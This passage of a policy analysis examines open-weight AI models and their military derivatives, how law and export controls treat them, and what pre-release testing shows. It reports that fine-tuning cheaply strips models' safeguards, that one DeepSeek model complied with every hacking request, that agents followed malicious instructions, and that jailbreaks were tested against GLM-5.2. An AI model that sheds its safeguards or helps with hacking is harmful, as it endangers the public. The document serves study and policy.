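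A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. Software companies already make them so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects a program they use. A bill of materials for a model could give the base model's name, version and cryptographic hash, each later modification and who made it, and the data used. It should also name any model whose outputs went into the training data, because otherwise it would not show distillation. EdgeRunner's list would have to include both its base model and the models that wrote and graded its training records.

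Such a list depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in, and checking it against the weights is a separate technical problem. But a false entry is a specific misstatement that a prosecutor or a customer can act on. Cursor, which initially didn't mention Kimi, would have broken a disclosure rule.

### What a ban on DeepSeek covers

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 bans DeepSeek's AI from the Defense Department's systems. The ban clearly covers a plain copy of DeepSeek's weights, but it may not cover a version that an American contractor has fine-tuned and sells under its own name.

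The contractor could argue that it developed the new model. The department could reply that DeepSeek still did nearly all of the training, which would be more than 99.99% of the computation for a fine-tune like the one in the example. The department has the better argument when the change is so small, but its argument would be weaker for a model like Composer 2, where the modifier did most of the training. Congress could avoid the dispute by explicitly covering derivatives and stating how much modification, if any, takes a model outside the ban.

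DeepSeek has also released versions of Llama, an American model, that it trained on the outputs of its own R1 model. A ban based on who developed a model would cover these versions, but one based only on the origin of the base weights would not. The draft federal contract clause of March 2026, which favours American AI systems, raises a similar difficulty because "American" could describe the seller, the base model or both.

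Disclosure to a procurement office is also narrower than disclosure to the public. The Pentagon could learn the full ancestry of every model on its classified networks and publish none of it. That would help the Pentagon manage its own risks, but other governments would learn nothing from it.

### Cost

Critics of SB 1047 worried that it would burden small companies and open-source developers. The blogger thezvi replies in *Guide to SB 1047* that, apart from some whistleblower protections and rules for large computing clusters, the bill did not apply to anyone who spent less than $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one. This fully answers the worry for the contractor in the example, who spent about $4.

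The duty is harder to justify for the original developer, who would have to consider dangerous uses by strangers and earns nothing from most of them. There is still a good economic reason to put it there, since one careful set of tests of Qwen by Alibaba would cost far less than having every modifier repeat the work. The greater worry is that developers who cannot control derivatives will decide not to publish the weights at all. How serious that loss would be depends on how much good open release does.

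A modifier who knows which base model it downloaded should be able to produce a bill of materials easily. This becomes hard when there is no record of an earlier model in the ancestry, and the law would need some exception for modifiers who are honestly uncertain.

### Evasion

Compute thresholds give developers an incentive to divide up the work. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute. Together they add 90%, but none crosses the EU's one-third threshold. SB 53 addresses this by keeping a running total of the compute used on a model, but partly undoes the benefit by also applying a test based on how much compute each person used. Legislators could fix that by making whoever takes the total over the threshold responsible for the resulting model, though a small final modification could then trigger a large duty.

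A more serious problem is that dangerous changes can be cheap. The House committees report that a user can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars in compute. SB 1047's $10 million threshold is thousands of times higher. The best reply, following the Commission's reasoning about foreseeability, is that the original developer should remain responsible for the removal of safeguards, because every developer of open weights knows that someone will try it and can test for it before release.

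Compute is a poor measure of foreseeability for military derivatives. A developer can foresee that an army might remove a model's refusals, but not what the model will learn from the army's classified targeting records. Training on those records may take no more compute than training on a set of recipes. A legislature that wanted to cover these derivatives would do better to base the modifier's duty on the intended use or the kind of data, with no compute threshold.

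Builders can also lie about their compute or their base model, and the penalties may be too small to deter them. According to Cooley, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation under SB 53, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones under the amended RAISE Act. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a covered model, that maximum would have been more than $10 million.

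### Harmless descendants

Most derivatives of any popular model are harmless. AI Singapore built one of its SEA-LION models on Qwen, and a company might use another Qwen derivative to sort customer complaints. A law that treats either as suspect because of its parent model would discourage useful work and might not make anyone safer.

Supporters of restrictions can point to real differences between base models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* cites US government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. These results are a good reason to be careful with that DeepSeek model and to test its derivatives, but a weaker reason to ban them all. People who modify a model can add safeguards as well as remove them, and a derivative that only classifies text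 may be unable to help a scammer.

The objection is therefore strongest against outright bans and much weaker against disclosure. A hospital that learns its software descends from DeepSeek can test it, keep it off the internet or replace it, and a modifier with a harmless product loses little by naming the base. A seller is not entitled to hide a Chinese name just because some customers will be prejudiced against it, as Cursor may have feared. SB 1047 also gave harmless derivatives some protection, because its test was whether a model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a program that sorts customer complaints would not give the original developer much to worry about.

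## The dispute over restricting release itself

Licences and disclosure laws apply only after someone has the weights, and an army can ignore both. Some lawmakers and researchers therefore want governments to decide whether developers may publish the most capable models. Opponents answer that an army denied one model will download another, and that a country that stops publishing models will lose influence over everyone who would have used them.

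### The case for deciding before publication

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that for some models companies were likely to build soon, "open-sourcing may pose sufficiently extreme risks to outweigh the benefits". They wanted developers to assess a model's risks before deciding whether to open-source it, and to consider options that are easier to reverse, such as releasing it in stages or giving access only to vetted researchers.

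Mistakes in the two directions have very different costs. A company that holds a model back for six months and finds nothing wrong can publish it then, and has lost six months. A company that publishes first and then finds a dangerous ability can do nothing about the copies. The RSIS commentary on ChatBIT makes the same point: "Once released, these models can be modified for use beyond their original purpose." (Its author goes on to recommend transparency and technical safeguards, though, and does not call for a ban on release.)

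The argument is stronger for armies than for criminals, who have to worry about the police and about whoever rents out the servers.

American lawmakers took up the question soon after the first Llama leaked. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta, criticising the "unrestrained and permissive" way it had distributed the model. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed licences for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The licences could allow open release of low-risk models and might limit riskier ones to vetted customers. A month later John Moolenaar and other House members from both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have made it easier for the Commerce Department to control exports of AI systems, including open ones.

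None of these proposals would clearly have stopped ChatBIT. Its probable base model took roughly 1,300 times less compute to train than the senators' threshold. The ENFORCE Act relied on a test of dangerous capabilities, which a 13-billion-parameter model from early 2023 probably lacked. People who cite ChatBIT as a reason to restrict release are making a prediction about later, much stronger models. That prediction may be right, but ChatBIT is weak evidence for it.

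### The case for keeping weights open

In response to the ChatBIT report, a Meta spokesperson told Reuters that the alleged role of one outdated American model was "irrelevant" when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI.

The trillion-dollar figure looks too high for AI alone. Luong puts AI capital spending by China's major cloud companies at under $40 billion in 2025, and cites a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for the whole country. Even at the higher rate, spending a trillion dollars would take about ten years. The point that the model was outdated is stronger, but it only describes the model's age when the story broke. The first Llama was Meta's newest model when it came out, and nothing prevents military researchers from starting with Meta's newest model next time.

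Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) put the argument more carefully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They focus on marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Showing that an open model can help with something harmful doesn't establish marginal risk, because the same help may be available through a web search. They designed their six-step framework for misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, but it can be applied to ChatBIT fairly easily.

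| Step | Applied to ChatBIT |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | PLA analysts get better or faster answers about foreign forces |
| Assess the risk without open models | Analysts already read the same public sources |
| Assess existing defences | Armies try to keep sensitive facts out of public sources |
| Find evidence of added risk | ChatBIT beat Vicuna slightly on word overlap |
| Ask how easily defenders can respond | The same precautions apply, and other armies can build similar tools |
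| State the uncertainties | Nobody outside knows whether a unit used it |

The fourth row is the weak one because Vicuna is itself a derivative of Llama, so the comparison cannot show what Llama added. To show that, the researchers would have had to test ChatBIT against a chatbot built on a Chinese model or an analyst with a search engine, and their paper includes neither comparison. The marginal risk looks low on the published evidence, mostly because there is so little evidence of any benefit to the PLA.

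Kapoor and colleagues found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk from faked intimate images and, at the time, a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws. They judged the research on several other kinds of misuse insufficient to assess the marginal risk.

Their finding on software flaws is now badly out of date. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that Chinese AI systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. The framework is meant to give different answers as models improve, so this doesn't count against it, but the 2024 answer can't be cited as settling the matter.

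A harder problem is that marginal risk depends on what others have already released. If each developer publishes a model only slightly better than the last open one, every release adds little risk and passes the marginal-risk test. After ten releases the total increase may be large, and no single developer is responsible for it. Someone has to assess that total, but a company deciding whether to release its own model has no reason to.

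The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, adopted the marginal-risk approach in its July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. That was a reasonable position in mid-2024, before Chinese open models first came close to the American frontier.

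By July 2025 the US government had moved from tolerating open models to promoting them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models, but it also said that "we need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values." The reasoning was that if businesses and universities around the world build on the best open models, the country that supplies those models gains geopolitical influence. Clegg had made a similar argument when Meta opened Llama to the Pentagon.

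There is decent evidence that Chinese models would replace any that were withheld. Luong reports that in early 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one composite index of ability and cost $1.20 per million tokens, compared with $4.81 for GPT-5.2. According to CNAS, agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. A government worried about misuse and dependence on China could therefore increase both by closing its own models.

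Restricting release would also hurt the American military. EdgeRunner 20B and Defense Llama both exist because American companies published weights. Without such weights, a contractor would have to persuade a closed developer to share its model or start from a Chinese one, which the Pentagon would be unlikely to accept.

In September 2026 Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. According to Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), the bill would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries. The Chinese state-owned newspaper attributes the bill to anxiety about China's progress, and it is probably right. In November, two senior House Republicans urged President Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost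 AI to counter China models*.

Moolenaar's record shows how far opinion in Congress has shifted. In 2024 he co-sponsored the bill to make open models easier to control. In November 2026 he and another chairman recommended building up American open models in their report on Chinese AI. The two positions are compatible, since a government can promote most open models and keep the power to stop a few. But the emphasis has changed, apparently because of competition from China.

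### The export rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration issued what would have been the first American export controls on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, but none for open weights. The bureau would normally approve applications for 18 allied countries and deny those for other countries.

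The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, gave reasons for control that apply at least as well to open models. It warned that stolen weights can be "copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", which is equally true of published weights. It also pointed to its 2022 finding that foreign militaries would use advanced AI for planning, logistics and radar jamming. But it exempted open weights, citing its general practice and the NTIA report.

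The exemption makes more sense given that the strongest models at the time were closed and the bureau wanted to address only the starkest risks at the frontier. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a closed model was also exempt if its training used fewer operations than that of the most advanced open model. Each large open release could therefore raise the threshold for closed models. Guarding a closed model achieves little when anyone can download a comparable one, although compute is only a rough measure of whether models are comparable.

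For derivatives, the rule did attach consequences to descent. A model made from an open one kept its parent's exemption unless the extra training used more operations than

max(2.5 × 10^25, 0.25 × C),

where C is the number of operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The second term only takes over once C passes 10^26.

Suppose the best open model was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. A quarter of that is 2 × 10^25, so the limit on added operations stays at 2.5 × 10^25. A company that added 2.4 × 10^25 operations to this model would have a model with a total of 1.04 × 10^26. That is above the general threshold, but the company could export it freely because it was built on an open model. If the company added 3 × 10^25 operations instead, it would need a licence to send the weights to a customer abroad, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

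Ordinary military fine-tuning fell far below the limit. By the earlier estimates, the limit was about 26,000 times the compute used for EdgeRunner 20B's training and about six million times the compute for one pass over ChatBIT's records. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, the test compared a modification with a fixed amount or with the best open model anywhere, regardless of which base model the modifier had used.

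The rule also covered some foreign models trained on chips subject to American export law, and ArentFox Schiff notes that fine-tuning or compressing such a model would not have removed it from control. This is about as close as American law has come to a duty that carries over from a model to its derivatives. The rule applied only to closed models, whose developers could usually say who had a copy.

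Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind it. According to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The bureau said it would not enforce the rule while it worked on a replacement.

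### The order against Anthropic and the bills of 2026

A year later the same administration applied export controls to a model more abruptly than its predecessor had. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, because it was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse American AI. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and so disabled both models for everyone. The administration lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but Mythos was at first restored only to some trusted American organisations.

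Supporters of control before release can fairly cite this case. The government changed its mind twice within weeks, and the company could carry out each decision. Had Anthropic published the weights, the order would have applied only to the copies Anthropic still ran, and a foreign intelligence service that had downloaded them would have kept its copy.

The strictest American order so far applied to models that their developer could already monitor and withdraw, while open models from Meta and NVIDIA, which nobody can withdraw, have faced nothing similar. This difference is defensible as long as the open models are much weaker, but becomes harder to defend as they catch up.

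Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to see top models up to 30 days before release. If testers miss a problem during that period, they can still act on it after release if the model is hosted, but not if its weights are open.

Several bills in Congress would turn some of this into law. In July, the FRONTIER Act proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By December, a revised FRONTIER Act was one of three major proposals, along with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models,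 and none has passed.

The MONITOR Act would matter most for open weights because it would require approval before an advanced model is released. After release, approval can no longer affect what an army downloads. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could discourage open release even without a ban, since developers might be liable for copies they cannot switch off. A court would first have to decide whether a model that someone else has fine-tuned still counts as the developer's.

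In July, after a hack by an OpenAI model, other members of the House proposed a "kill switch" bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The government could use this power to stop a model running in a company's data centre, but not copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

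### Beijing's limits on its own models

An American decision to hold back its best models would have more effect on the rest of the world if China did the same. China's commerce ministry discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in mid-2026. Two people familiar with the meetings told Reuters that the talks covered the most advanced models, both closed and more open ones. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models to the public or, in some cases, outside China. This proposal is close to what the four American senators suggested in 2024.

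The draft rules that followed on 16 October are much milder. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover anything already in the public domain through open-source release. A ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences and that exporters could generally proceed as soon as they had reported (谢 and 黄, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

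*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the restrictions on large models apply to any model that used more than 10^26 training operations, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for abilities. Luong lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the largest Chinese model of 2025 by both training operations and parameters. With 1.5 × 10^25 operations and 1 trillion parameters, it would have been under both numerical limits. The top-ten test is likely to cover more models, and its results depend on who does the ranking.

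Stan's source is a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Six days after the draft appeared, the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and abroad. On this evidence, Beijing is not stopping its leading developers from publishing. But it has created a step at which it could refuse permission, and officials can tighten an automatic licence later without writing a new law.

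Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the outright bans would cover core technologies of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defence. China would thus allow base models to leave the country but not their military derivatives. According to Stan, the rules for sensitive data also apply to models of any size, so they could cover a fine-tune that uses too little compute to reach any compute threshold. They restrict only what leaves China, not what the PLA builds there.

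None of these limits would hurt the PLA. Restrictions on foreign access would leave Chinese models, including unreleased ones, available inside China. If both countries closed their best models, armies in third countries would have fewer good models to build on, but the PLA would still have domestic ones. A joint policy of restraint might be worth having for other reasons, but it would do little about the PLA case that started the dispute.

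### What would have happened without Llama

Both sides make claims about what would have happened if Meta had kept Llama closed. Nobody can test those claims directly, but the release dates of other models help. Zhipu and Tsinghua University published ChatGLM-6B, a smaller Chinese model, in March 2023, within weeks of the first Llama. Baichuan, another Chinese company, published a 13-billion-parameter model that July. ChatBIT's builders could have used the Baichuan model, which was the same size as their Llama and already better at Chinese, and still had almost a year before their paper appeared in June 2024.

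Llama probably saved the PLA's researchers some months, and perhaps gave them a better starting point for their first experiments. By 2026 it no longer offered that advantage, because military buyers could ask for four Chinese model families by name. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

The reply is that these substitutes are partly American. If Chinese companies built their models with Llama's help, its release helped create the alternatives that now make it seem unimportant. This argument has some support. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) says the company adopted Llama's approach to training, and *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) says the detailed design of DeepSeek's first general model largely followed Llama's.

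These companies, though, mainly took the design, which Meta described in a paper, and trained their own weights. A competent laboratory could have followed that paper even if Meta had kept the weights. To prevent that, a government would have to restrict research papers, which the proposals for licensing release do not attempt. DeepSeek built R1 on its own V3. Luong's paper lists R1 as built on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, which would be stronger evidence of dependence, but that description fits only the small distilled versions.

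Distillation strengthens the reply but points to a different remedy. The evidence that Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models mostly concerns ChatGPT and Claude, whose weights are closed. Keeping Llama's weights closed too would not have stopped developers from training on ChatGPT's outputs. The January 2025 rule added no restrictions on access to models through online services, and China's draft adds none either. A government that wanted to prevent distillation would need to control who can use closed models and how much.

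It is harder to judge what Chinese engineers learned from working directly with Llama's weights. Thousands of people practised fine-tuning on them and wrote software for them, and some of that skill must have gone into later Chinese models. Luong also leaves open whether China's openness is a strategic preference or an adaptation to its shortage of chips. If Meta's example made openness respectable, its effect could be larger than any comparison of release dates suggests. The effect could also be close to nothing, since Chinese companies had their own commercial reasons to publish.

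On balance, the case against restricting release is better supported for Llama and for most open models since. Withholding a model that is no better than what Chinese companies already publish would hurt its other users a good deal and barely hinder the PLA. The case for restriction would be much stronger if an American developer were about to publish a model clearly better than any the PLA could get in China. That doesn't seem to be the case now. When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it claimed only to have the most capable open-weight model in the United States.

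## What tests of the published weights establish about a military derivative

Whether to release a strong model depends partly on what an army could make of it. Developers and governments try to find out by testing the weights before or soon after publication. These tests can be very good evidence about the published model, but the army's version has different weights, which the testers have usually never seen.

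### Why testing gives a lower bound

A test measures one set of weights, but people usually want to make a claim about every model a builder could produce from those weights with a given budget and data.

Let c(w) be the score that a model with weights w gets on a test of some dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers. Let R(b, D) be the set of all models that a builder could make from the published weights, w₀, with budget b and data D. The worst case is then

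W(b, D) = the highest c(w) among all models in R(b, D).

A builder can leave the published weights w₀ unchanged, so the worst case is at least their score, c(w₀). A more careful tester fine-tunes the model first, which usually gives a higher score. But an army with at least the tester's money, skill and data, plus secret data of its own, could make the tester's model and many others, so the tester's score is a lower bound on the army's worst case.

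Suppose the published model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and a tester with a $50,000 budget fine-tunes it to solve 35%. An army's best derivative would then solve at least 35%, but the test doesn't show whether it would solve 36% or 90%.

Alarming results from tests of the published weights are more useful than reassuring ones. If a cheap fine-tune makes a model dangerous, an army can do the same, but if it doesn't, the tester has learned only that one attempt failed.

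The argument depends on the army being as good at training models as the tester is. A leading AI company is probably better at this than most defence ministries, so its best attempt could match or exceed anything a small country's army would manage.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 requests for help with planning a strike, and the model refuses every one. Count any helpful answer as a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

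(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.)

A rate just under 1% may still be too high. An intelligence staff that sends 20,000 such requests a day could get almost 200 helpful answers. The 1% limit also holds only if the trials are independent and typical of real use. If the 300 requests are rewordings of ten questions, they may be worth little more than ten trials, and ten trials without a helpful answer only show that the rate is below about 26%. Someone searching for a wording that works will succeed much more often than the average rate suggests.

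The limit on the failure rate applies only to the tested model and to prompts like the tested ones. A derivative has its own failure rate, and the tester has run no trials on it. With zero trials, the formula gives (1 − p)^0 = 1 for every p, so the data do not rule out any failure rate for the derivative.

Testing many derivatives would help less than it seems to, because an army tries several recipes and keeps the model that works best rather than picking a version at random. A tester who made 300 fine-tuned versions and found none of them dangerous could conclude only that fewer than 1% of versions made by the same recipe are dangerous.

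### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that tests of an open release should cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The researchers left out self-improvement, the third category of severe risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was not close to a dangerous level there.

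The tests of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build an equally good model from scratch.

For biology, they trained gpt-oss further on specialist material and gave it a web browser. They compared it with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. On four more tests, run with the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3–5 points more than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It scored above the human expert baseline on one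 test of long written answers, but was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols.

For cybersecurity, the model was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden string. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero without hints.

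OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, the company's label for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The design is much better than checking whether the released version refuses dangerous requests, which was the usual practice. The cybersecurity result is the more convincing of the two, because Wallace and colleagues can explain it. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and training on more hacking puzzles doesn't teach a model to avoid these mistakes. The original model also never refused the cyber tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove.

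Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may have fallen short of the true maximum. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no real-world zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's maker. Their tools were simple, and they did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also fine-tuned only their own model, so its lead over the other open models is probably exaggerated.

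At least two Chinese developers have since run their own checks before releasing weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from August 2026, reports that Zhipu (now Z.ai) held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Moonshot compared two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one trained with hacking material and one without. This comparison measures the effect of omitting that material, which is different from testing how dangerous the finished model can be made.

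### When the adversary is a state

The attacker OpenAI imagined resembles a well-funded company more than a major army. Its budget of a few million dollars is small for a defence ministry, given that a single Pentagon deal with Scale AI was worth up to $100 million. A military cyber unit may also have a private collection of zero-days, data of a kind that OpenAI's training set lacked.

A state can also let a model fail many times. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. They consider this a likely deterrent for attackers trying to stay hidden on a live system but feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws offline, and many states run such groups.

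OpenAI also designed its threshold with other attackers in mind. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A state weapons programme employs specialists, so how much the model would speed up their work is more relevant, and a rating below "High" doesn't measure that. OpenAI didn't test targeting, war planning or surveillance either, although a derivative can do well on military subjects, as EdgeRunner 20B did on some tests.

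China and the United States can train a comparable model from scratch, so the assumption that the attacker can't is false for them. The published weights probably add little to the worst case for these two countries, because their domestic laboratories could supply a model as good or better. The weights do save them time and money, which a test of dangerous capabilities does not measure.

The assumption fits a country with a well-funded military and no leading AI laboratory much better, because such a country does depend on published weights. However, it may have far more money and secret data than the attacker OpenAI modeled. Worst-case studies are therefore most relevant to these states, but still leave a good deal unknown about them.

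### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, can download a Chinese model and test it in the United States without asking anyone in China.

CAISI tested the published weights of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on the agency's own cloud servers and never queried Z.ai's service. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. They judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

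CAISI also used the weights to check Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test whose questions are not public. The model can't have seen those questions in training, which makes its score more trustworthy, but outsiders can't repeat the test to verify the result.

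CAISI is not neutral. When it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report made clear that "American AI dominates". But some of CAISI's tests are public, so anyone who doubts its scores can run those tests on the same weights.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. The model refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules). It never refused any of the ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose.

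CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed. It calls its safeguard results "a lower bound" because they measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. The capability scores are also a lower bound, because a builder could raise them by training the model further.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. (CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 had given it 21.4% on the same benchmark, so small differences in set-up can move a score by a few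 points.)

The scores include partial credit. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. By the earlier formula, 0 successes in 41 trials puts Kimi K3's success rate below about 7% at 95% confidence. But all 41 flaws are in one piece of software, so this is weak evidence of how often it would succeed against other software.

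Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, and it finished the attack once in ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI do not describe a fine-tuned version of the model.

If a PLA unit runs GLM-5.2 unchanged, the US government can use CAISI's evaluations to learn roughly what the model can do without spying on the unit. If the unit fine-tunes its copy, CAISI's scores are a starting point for estimating what that copy can do. CAISI could improve the estimate by doing its own fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which also wouldn't require China's permission.

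### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what free models can do.

Moonshot had not set out to teach the model to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company saw the ability grow as it trained the model further, and traced the growth to security material in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

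Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model supplies.

| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
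| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, so Moonshot's test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it has 21, the model completed two fewer tasks with the data removed, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even if the difference is real, removing the data eliminated about a sixth of the model's gain over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points).

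The released Kimi K3.1 Pro is still very good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level, but neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

An army with its own hacking material could train the model on it. The 90.5% version gives a rough idea of how much ability the model might regain, but the army's version could do better, since a cyber unit may have better material than Moonshot removed. Restoring the data might also help little if removing it had little effect. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model that had the full amount. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore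 see no quick gain from putting such data back.

Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since few developers have shown how much their precautions reduce a model's abilities. The small effect suggests that a developer who wants a strong coding model without a strong hacking model will have to remove much more than the obvious material.

### A base model that refuses military requests

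A developer's test showing that its published model refuses to select targets or plan attacks is almost no evidence that the model will still refuse after a defence ministry retrains it. Further training can remove a published model's safeguards. When OpenAI retrained its own gpt-oss, the resulting version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Scale AI made Defense Llama partly because military users were tired of refusals.

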